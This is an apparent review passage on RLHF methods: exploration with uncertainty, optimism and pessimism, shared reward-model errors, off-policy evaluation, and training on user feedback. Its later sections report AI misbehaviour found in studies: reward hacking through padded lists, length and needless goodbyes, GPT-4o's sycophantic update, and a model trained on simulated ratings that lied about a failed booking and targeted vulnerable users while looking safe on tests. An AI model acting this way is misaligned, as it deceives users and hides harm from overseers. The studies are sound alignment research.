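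A Bradley-Terry-Luce reward model with linear rewards has the same form if x is the difference between two responses' feature vectors and a win for the first response counts as a reward of 1. The paper studies feedback on one option at a time, but by inference its two ways of randomizing θ also work for a reward model fitted to comparisons. The first draws θ from a normal distribution centered on the best fit, with a covariance proportional to the inverse of an information matrix like ADPO's. The second adds random noise to every past reward, refits the model and acts greedily on the result. The second method needs no formula for the uncertainty, so it extends easily to neural networks.

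Kveton and colleagues bound the regret of both methods by d√(n log K), ignoring logarithms in n, where d is the number of features, K the number of options and n the number of rounds. The proof for the second method requires every option to have at most one non-zero feature, a condition no text embedding satisfies. Both proofs assume that rewards follow the model.

The bounds don't apply directly to comparisons. A bandit learner tries to maximize the reward it observes. If that reward were wins, the learner would keep pairing its best response with a terrible one. It therefore needs a separate rule for choosing the second response, such as the one in double Thompson sampling.

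Thompson sampling also needs a prior, a distribution over parameters before any data arrive. *Online Posterior Sampling with a Diffusion Prior* (2024), by Kveton and four co-authors, uses a diffusion model as the prior. Diffusion models, the type of model behind many image generators, can represent more complicated priors than the usual normal distribution.

### Exploration with a language model

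*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest demonstration of these ideas in RLHF. It trains a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 prompts. Kveton was not involved, but Zheng Wen, a co-author of *Garbage In, Reward Out*, was.

Their reward model is an epistemic neural network, which represents uncertainty about its own predictions. One shared network reads the prompt and response, and 100 small add-on networks, or heads, each compute a different plausible reward. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and the algorithm requests a judgement on the pair whose predicted preference probability varies most across the heads. The variance is 0.09 if half the heads predict 20% and half predict 80%, but zero if they all predict 50%, so the algorithm avoids pairs that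 the model confidently predicts are ties. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, it chose to compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than two ways of saying "positive".

The policy also trains on pairs that nobody judged, made up of the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards. This may explain why seeking uncertainty works here even though InfoMax did badly with DPO in Melikidze and colleagues' tests. DPO has to train on the pairs that annotators judge, whereas a reward model can learn from an uncertain pair and then be used to pick a pair with a clear difference in reward for the policy to train on. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model and could not make that approach competitive.

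Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. The remedy was an "affirmative nudge", a small constant added to the training signal, which is otherwise a response's predicted chance of winning minus one half. If one response in a pair has a predicted 80% chance of winning, the signals are +0.3 and −0.3. A nudge of 0.05, for example, would make them +0.35 and −0.25, so training would reinforce the better response slightly more than it suppressed the worse one.

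The method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. The offline baseline collects all its comparisons from the starting model before training the reward model and policy. Online updates with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than this baseline, so only part of the tenfold reduction comes from exploration.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences simulated the choices in these experiments, in place of human participants. The same simulator determined the final win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would have scored well.

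Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving in labels, with 1 million matching 1 billion for offline RLHF. They fitted a curve to each method's win rates and extended it. The training set had 200,000 prompts, so the offline curve runs 5,000 times beyond the data. The projection is also sensitive to the curves' exponents. Starting from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels, lowering the ratio of the exponents by an eighth would reduce the projected saving to about 350-fold.

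Thompson sampling can also work without a separate reward model. In *POETS*, Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026) train several policies on randomly reweighted copies of the same data and pick one at random for each response. The policies share most of their weights, so 16 of them add only 7.7% to the running time. Menet and colleagues test the method on scientific design, mathematics and code, where a program can compute the reward, so its value for human preferences is an open question.

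### Optimism and pessimism

Suppose a reward model estimates response A's reward at 2.0 ± 0.3 and response B's at 2.2 ± 1.0. An optimistic rule compares the upper ends, 2.3 and 3.2, and picks B. A pessimistic rule compares the lower ends, 1.7 and 1.2, and picks A.

Optimism makes sense while the system is still collecting feedback. If B is bad, annotators will rate it poorly and its estimate will fall after a few poor responses. With a fixed dataset, no new feedback will correct the estimate, and the trained policy may give B to every user. Optimization makes this worse because it selects the highest estimates, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high.

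In *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank*, Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2022) apply pessimism to logged clicks. As an example, they compare a restaurant with an average rating of 5.0 from 5 reviews to one with 4.8 from 1,000. On a scale from 0 to 5, the standard 95% lower bounds they use are about 2.3 and 4.6, so a pessimist chooses the second restaurant.

They prove that choosing the option with the highest lower bound loses at most twice the best option's error margin. If every option's true value is within its error margin of its estimate, the best option's lower bound is at most two margins below its true value. The chosen option's lower bound is at least as high, and its true value is no lower than that bound. The data therefore need to cover only the best option well, whereas a rule that uses plain averages can choose badly if any option is poorly covered.

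In tests on search data with simulated clicks, pessimism beat plain estimates at almost every margin width. The margins the theory recommends were too wide to be useful, so Cief and colleagues tuned them. They also tested pessimism with the wrong model of how users click. It lost one such test to an estimator that did not rely on that model, and won another. Kveton also co-authored *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024), which extends the approach to several objectives.

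Error bars on reward estimates are hard to compute for language models. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2025) avoids computing them. It fits a reward function to people's choices and adds a bonus for reward functions under which some policy could do very well. This bonus gives optimism for online training, and reversing its sign gives pessimism for fixed data. In practice, the pessimistic version adds a term to the DPO loss that pulls the policy towards a chosen distribution of responses, and the optimistic version pushes it away. The regret bound grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, but it includes the factor exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward parameters. For C = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 160,000, so the bound gives little information about a realistic training run.

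Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large a pessimistic penalty should be. They imagine an adversary who can lower the rewards but is penalized, with strength β, for moving away from the reward model's distribution. If that distribution is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the pessimistic reward is m − s²/(2β) and the optimistic one is m + s²/(2β). They set β equal to the strength of the RLHF penalty for leaving the reference policy, although the two need not match. If the error bars for A and B are standard deviations, β = 1 gives pessimistic rewards of 1.96 and 1.70. With β = 0.1, they are 1.55 and −2.80, which practically rules out B. When the two strengths are set equal, weakening the penalty for leaving the reference policy therefore increases the pessimism.

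### Safe exploration

Exploration means showing people some worse responses, which paid annotators expect but users of a live product do not. Two papers that Kveton co-authored in 2019 describe ways to limit this exposure by staying close to a ranking that already works. *BubbleRank* starts from the existing ranking and gradually swaps items as clicks show that a lower one is more attractive. *Conservative Exploration using Interleaving* mixes untested items into a trusted list.

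This is harder to do with a chatbot's answer, because combining half of a trusted answer with half of an untested one rarely makes a usable reply. The closest equivalent in RLHF is the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

In this research, a policy is "safe" if its measured reward is not much worse than a baseline's. Suppose the baseline averages 0.9 and the safety rule allows a 1% drop, to 0.891. A policy that matches the baseline on 99% of prompts and scores zero on the rest satisfies the rule, even if all the failures are on questions about drug doses. Safety in alignment has to cover such failures. It also has to cover harm that the rule does not, because the reward does not measure it, such as an answer that pleases the user and helps them hurt someone else.

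### Errors that reward models share

Pessimism works only if the error bars are wide where the reward model is wrong. A common way to estimate them is to train an ensemble of reward models and measure how much their scores differ. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that their scores for a single response varied widely. In a simulated problem with three options, ignoring this uncertainty gave a 39% chance that optimization would leave the policy worse than it started. Accounting for it cut that chance to 0.15%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and average to zero.

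Suppose instead that all the reward models overrate long answers. A concise answer deserves 1.5, and five models score it 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.8. A padded answer deserves 1.0, but the models score it 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1. The padded answer leads by 0.5 on the average score and by 0.7 on the lowest score, so pessimism makes the mistake worse.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this pattern in real reward models. They pre-trained five small language models from different random seeds and fine-tuned five reward models from each. The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they disagreed once a policy had been optimized against one of them. Ensembles reduced the problem. When a single reward model picked the best of several summaries, its choice beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time. The rate rose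 to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pre-training, and to 90% with one whose members were pre-trained separately.

But ensembles did not stop reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. About 8% of answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when policies were trained for quality, and became short and omitted numbers when policies were trained for factual accuracy. Policies trained against individual members of the ensemble changed in similar ways. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but their members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

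They warn that epistemic neural networks may have the same weakness. The network that Asghari and colleagues use may be especially prone to it, because its 100 heads share one backbone, and the better ensembles were more diverse because their members were pre-trained separately.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only one reward model. Training reinforces a response if its reward is above the average for its group and suppresses it if the reward is below. The method calculates how far the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse that decision, and gives less weight to responses where a small change would reverse it. If a change of size 0.1 would reverse the decision and the method guards against changes of 0.05, the response gets half its usual weight. The method had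 the highest win rate in most of the paper's tests, as judged by a stronger reward model. It should help least with a strong shared bias, because a response that scores far above average for being long would keep nearly all its weight.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve this either. As with the earlier cycle of preferences, it only shrinks the error bars around a wrong prediction. New human judgements of the optimized policy's responses are more useful, since they cover the region where the reward model is extrapolating. This is a good reason to collect feedback online, although online feedback won't fix the problem if the annotators also prefer padded answers.

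The choice of judge matters for the same reason. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their trained policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and a general language model not trained on that data. The language model detected more reward hacking.

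## Learning from logged and implicit feedback

New human judgements cost money, but deployed systems collect clicks, ratings and follow-up messages for free. This feedback covers only what the system showed, and people give it for many reasons besides the quality of a response.

### What a click reveals

Suppose a search page lists three results, each of which would attract 30% of the people who look at it. If people read from the top and stop at the first result they like, the first result gets clicks from 30% of visitors, the second from 21% and the third from 14.7%. Click counts alone would make the third result look about half as good as the first.

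The cascade model assumes that a user scans down a list, clicks the first attractive item and stops. If the user clicks the third of five items, the first two failed to attract them, and they may never have seen the last two. The estimate of an item's appeal is therefore its clicks divided by the number of times users examined it, which can be smaller than the number of times it appeared.

*Cascading Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2015) turned this model into a bandit problem. Its algorithms estimate each item's appeal, add a bonus for items that few users have examined, and show the items with the highest totals. Their regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

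In one experiment, Kveton and colleagues put the most promising items last. With 16 items and lists of eight, this cut the better algorithm's regret over 100,000 rounds from 149 clicks to 60, probably because users examined more of the weaker items before clicking. The researchers warn that such lists could annoy people. The model's reward does not capture that annoyance, since a click counts the same anywhere in the list.

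They also simulated users who break the model's assumptions by clicking several items and sometimes leaving dissatisfied. The algorithm treated the last click as a sign of satisfaction and still seemed to learn the best list. But every item in this test was equally likely to satisfy a user who clicked on it, so the test didn't include clickbait, which attracts many clicks but satisfies few people.

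Clicks and chatbot feedback are useful only with a model of how people produce them. A user who leaves an answer unrated may have disliked it, got what they needed or never noticed the rating button.

### Evaluating a new policy on old feedback

ADPO+ uses stored labels to train a policy, while off-policy evaluation uses them to estimate how people would judge a new policy without running another study. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which Kveton co-authored, applies off-policy evaluation to rankings. A policy produces a ranked list of responses to a prompt, and a person reorders them. The policy scores 1 if its first response is also the person's favorite and 0 if not, and its value is its average score.

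Suppose there are only two responses, A and B. People always see both and always prefer B. The logging policy ranks A first 90% of the time, while the new policy ranks B first 90% of the time, so the new policy's true value is 0.9.

The direct method fits a Plackett-Luce reward model to the logged rankings and uses it to predict how often people would agree with the new policy. Any error in the reward model carries over to this estimate. If the fitted model gives B only an 80% chance of winning, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

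Inverse propensity scoring requires no reward model. It weights each logged score by the list's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. When the logging policy ranks A first, the score is 0. In the other 10% of cases, the score is 1 and the weight is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The weighted scores average 0.9, the correct value, but each is either 0 or 9, so their variance is 0.1 × 81 − 0.81 = 7.29. Even with 1,000 observations, the standard error is 0.085.

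Doubly robust estimation starts from the direct method's estimate and adds the weighted average of the reward model's errors on the logged data. It is right on average if either the reward model or the logged probabilities are correct. In the example, the correction averages 0.16, which raises the estimate from 0.74 to 0.9, and the variance is only about 0.30.

The set-based estimator, SetIPS, ignores the order in which the logging policy listed the responses. Once a person has picked B from the pair, SetIPS records the probability that the new policy would rank B first. That probability is always 0.9, so there is no variance. If the two policies would show different sets of responses, SetIPS still needs weights, but they are usually less extreme than the weights for ordered lists. The method assumes that the order of a list doesn't affect people's choices. This assumption fails if people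 favor the first response.

Bhargava and colleagues tested the estimators on 500 Nectar prompts with seven existing answers each. Phi-3 was the logging policy and Llama 3 the target, with mixtures of the two in between. SetIPS was the most accurate for lists of more than two responses, and ordinary propensity scoring was the least accurate at every length. The direct method did well for pairs, but so would a constant guess of 0.5, because the expected score was close to 0.5 for most prompts. In separate synthetic tests, noise in the features made the reward model misspecified. The direct method became less accurate than the propensity methods, while the doubly robust estimators lost less accuracy.

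A policy's value measures agreement with people's top choice among the policy's own responses, so a developer can't use it to determine which model gives better answers. A policy split evenly between two equally good responses scores 0.5, the same as if both were equally bad. A policy that reliably ranks a mediocre answer above a terrible one would score higher.

The test also used a fixed set of only seven answers. The policies were Phi-3's and Llama 3's probabilities for those answers, rescaled to sum to 1, and neither model wrote any of the answers itself. With free-form text, the weights can become enormous. If a new model gives each token (a word or part of a word) in a 200-token answer 1.05 times the probability that the old model did, the weight for that answer is about 17,000. If the old model never wrote the kind of answer that the new one favors, there is no feedback to reweight.

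### Training on logged conversations

Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, another paper with Kveton as a co-author, avoid these weights during training. Let w be a logged conversation's probability under the new policy p divided by its probability under the logging policy p₀, and let r be its reward, which cannot be negative. Since w is always at least 1 + log w, the average of w · r is at least the average of

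r · (1 + log p − log p₀).

Only log p depends on the new policy, so we can maximize the average of r · log p. This is supervised fine-tuning in which a conversation with reward 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with reward 0.1. The bound is tight only when the two policies are similar. It replaces w = 1.1 with 1.095, but w = 9 with 3.2.

The basic method, ReFit, still trains the model to imitate bad conversations a little. A variant called SWiFt subtracts the average reward for the same task from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 become 1, 0 and −1, so training discourages the worst of the three. The lower bound no longer holds once rewards can be negative.

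The goal was to train agents that ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. In the experiments, though, a scripted user posed a problem, encouraged the agent to think harder and then asked for a final answer. The user never supplied any missing information, so the results provide little evidence that the agent learned to ask useful questions. GPT-4o graded the conversations, and its overall grade was the reward.

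SWiFt was the most accurate method in 7 of 12 tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On science questions from the ARC dataset, with written reasoning, it got 80% right. The best competing method, which imitates only high-reward conversations, got 76%, and the untrained model got 38%. SWiFt did worse than DPO on math tutoring problems without written reasoning, getting 10% right compared with 21%.

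One result raises doubts about using an AI judge as the reward. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 28% to 70% after training, but GPT-4o's overall grade fell from 5.87 to 5.59 out of 10, a change within the margin of error. A developer choosing by the reward would have kept the untrained model. GPT-4o also graded the untrained model slightly higher for correctness, so either it missed many wrong answers or the automatic accuracy check rejected many right ones.

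Conversations with real users come without grades, but users' replies often show what was wrong with an answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), which did not involve Kveton, presents a method for learning from these replies. The method computes the probability of each word in the model's original answer twice, with and without the user's next message in the prompt. If a user complains about getting a full sentence instead of just a yes or no, the extra words become less likely when the complaint is in the prompt. Training then makes them less likely without it. The method uses the language model to interpret replies, much as the cascade model is used to interpret clicks.

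Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations. Its win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its scores on four other tests rose by 0.8 to 2.5 points. The conversations came from the roughly 3% of a larger collection that passed a filter for signs of feedback. Training on unfiltered conversations raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 1.4 points and slightly lowered the score on hard math and coding prompts.

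Other models wrote the logged answers, and the dataset does not include the probabilities those models assigned to them. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore could not use propensity weighting, and they acknowledge that their training objective is biased. They also warn that the method alone cannot distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behavior.

### Ranking models from selected comparisons

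Platforms that rank chatbots by human votes often use past votes to choose the next pair to show, which can distort the ranking. In the earlier cycle of A, B and C, leaving out one pair changed the fitted rewards.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with propensity weights. If the platform had a 5% chance of choosing a pair, a vote on that pair gets a weight of 20. The estimates then approach the Bradley-Terry-Luce fit that would result if all pairs appeared equally often, as long as every pair has some minimum chance of appearing. The result no longer depends on which pairs the platform chose to show, but the cycle is still estimated as a three-way tie.

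The method also supplements the human votes with an AI judge's preferences, which it corrects using those votes. Suppose the judge prefers one model's answer on 70% of a large set of prompts, but overstates that model's win rate by 10 percentage points on the prompts where people voted. The corrected estimate is 60%. In simulations with ten models and 10,000 votes, the method correctly certified the top model in 74% of trials. Without the judge, adaptive selection did so in 52% of trials and uniform selection in 38%.

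A reward model simulated the human votes in these experiments. When the judge was used alone, the 90% confidence intervals for at least one pair of models almost never contained the true difference. Sargent and colleagues also prove that, when human preferences are noisy, a platform cannot phase out human votes on a pair without losing precision.

Human votes are the standard of truth here. The method can correct a judge that disagrees with people, but it can't correct the people.

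### Approval as a target

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

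OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' reaction. These users were rating the new model's own responses, so there was no logging-policy mismatch to correct.

Propensity weighting corrects for which responses people saw, but not for how they reacted to them. The average feedback on a response can be written as u + b, where u is the response's real value to the person and b is extra approval due to flattery or a mistake the person missed. With correct weights, the estimate for a new policy approaches its average u plus its average b. As with the errors that reward models share, neither more data nor pessimism removes b. Training on this feedback therefore rewards a policy for raising b as well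 as u.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. Reweighting the good ratings would not expose the lie, because the users who gave them believed it.

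In another task, simulated users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Even when only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging these urges, it learned to recognize those users from hints about their personalities, and it encouraged them while behaving well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial increase in either. Because Williams and colleagues programmed the users' reactions, the experiments show how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how common such feedback is.

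In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would attach a heart to a message, which they do about 0.1% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score forecast the change in the rate of hearts with a correlation of 0.95. Training a policy on the reward model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, increased hearts by up to 28% in a live test.

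The policy also learned to add needless goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!", an example of reward hacking. Goodbyes probably scored well because people often use a heart to close a conversation warmly.

### Possible remedies

A better model of how people give feedback might correct the bias toward goodbyes, for instance by comparing closing messages only with other closing messages. Other biases are harder to remove. The reward model for hearts sometimes penalized valid refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them, and filtering the training data helped only marginally. In the booking task, a good rating after a lie looks the same as one after a real booking, so a developer would need other information, such as the booking system's records, to tell them apart.

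Delayed judgements could supply some of it, since a traveler eventually finds out there is no ticket. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it reported no results. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to model. These signals are also ambiguous, because people may return to a chatbot that helps them or to one they have come to depend on.

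One case supports using expert judgement. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that did not show up in the user test, although they did not identify it as sycophancy. The company has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user tests look good. Expert time is scarce, but Sargent and colleagues' approach might make it go further. User ratings would serve as the cheap judge, and expert verdicts on randomly chosen responses would serve as the standard. The researchers did not test this use, and their result on human votes suggests that even if it works, the expert checks could never stop entirely.

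Adding other objectives to training has had mixed results. Han and colleagues kept rewards for helpfulness and safety in training, but both scores fell when they added the reward for hearts. A smaller weight on hearts limited the loss of helpfulness, but safety still fell about as much, and hearts rose by only 9.7%. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into training, harmful behavior fell only a little while scores on safety tests improved, so the model looked safer than it was. Filtering out problematic conversations with an AI judge worked somewhat better, but the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the judge did not detect.
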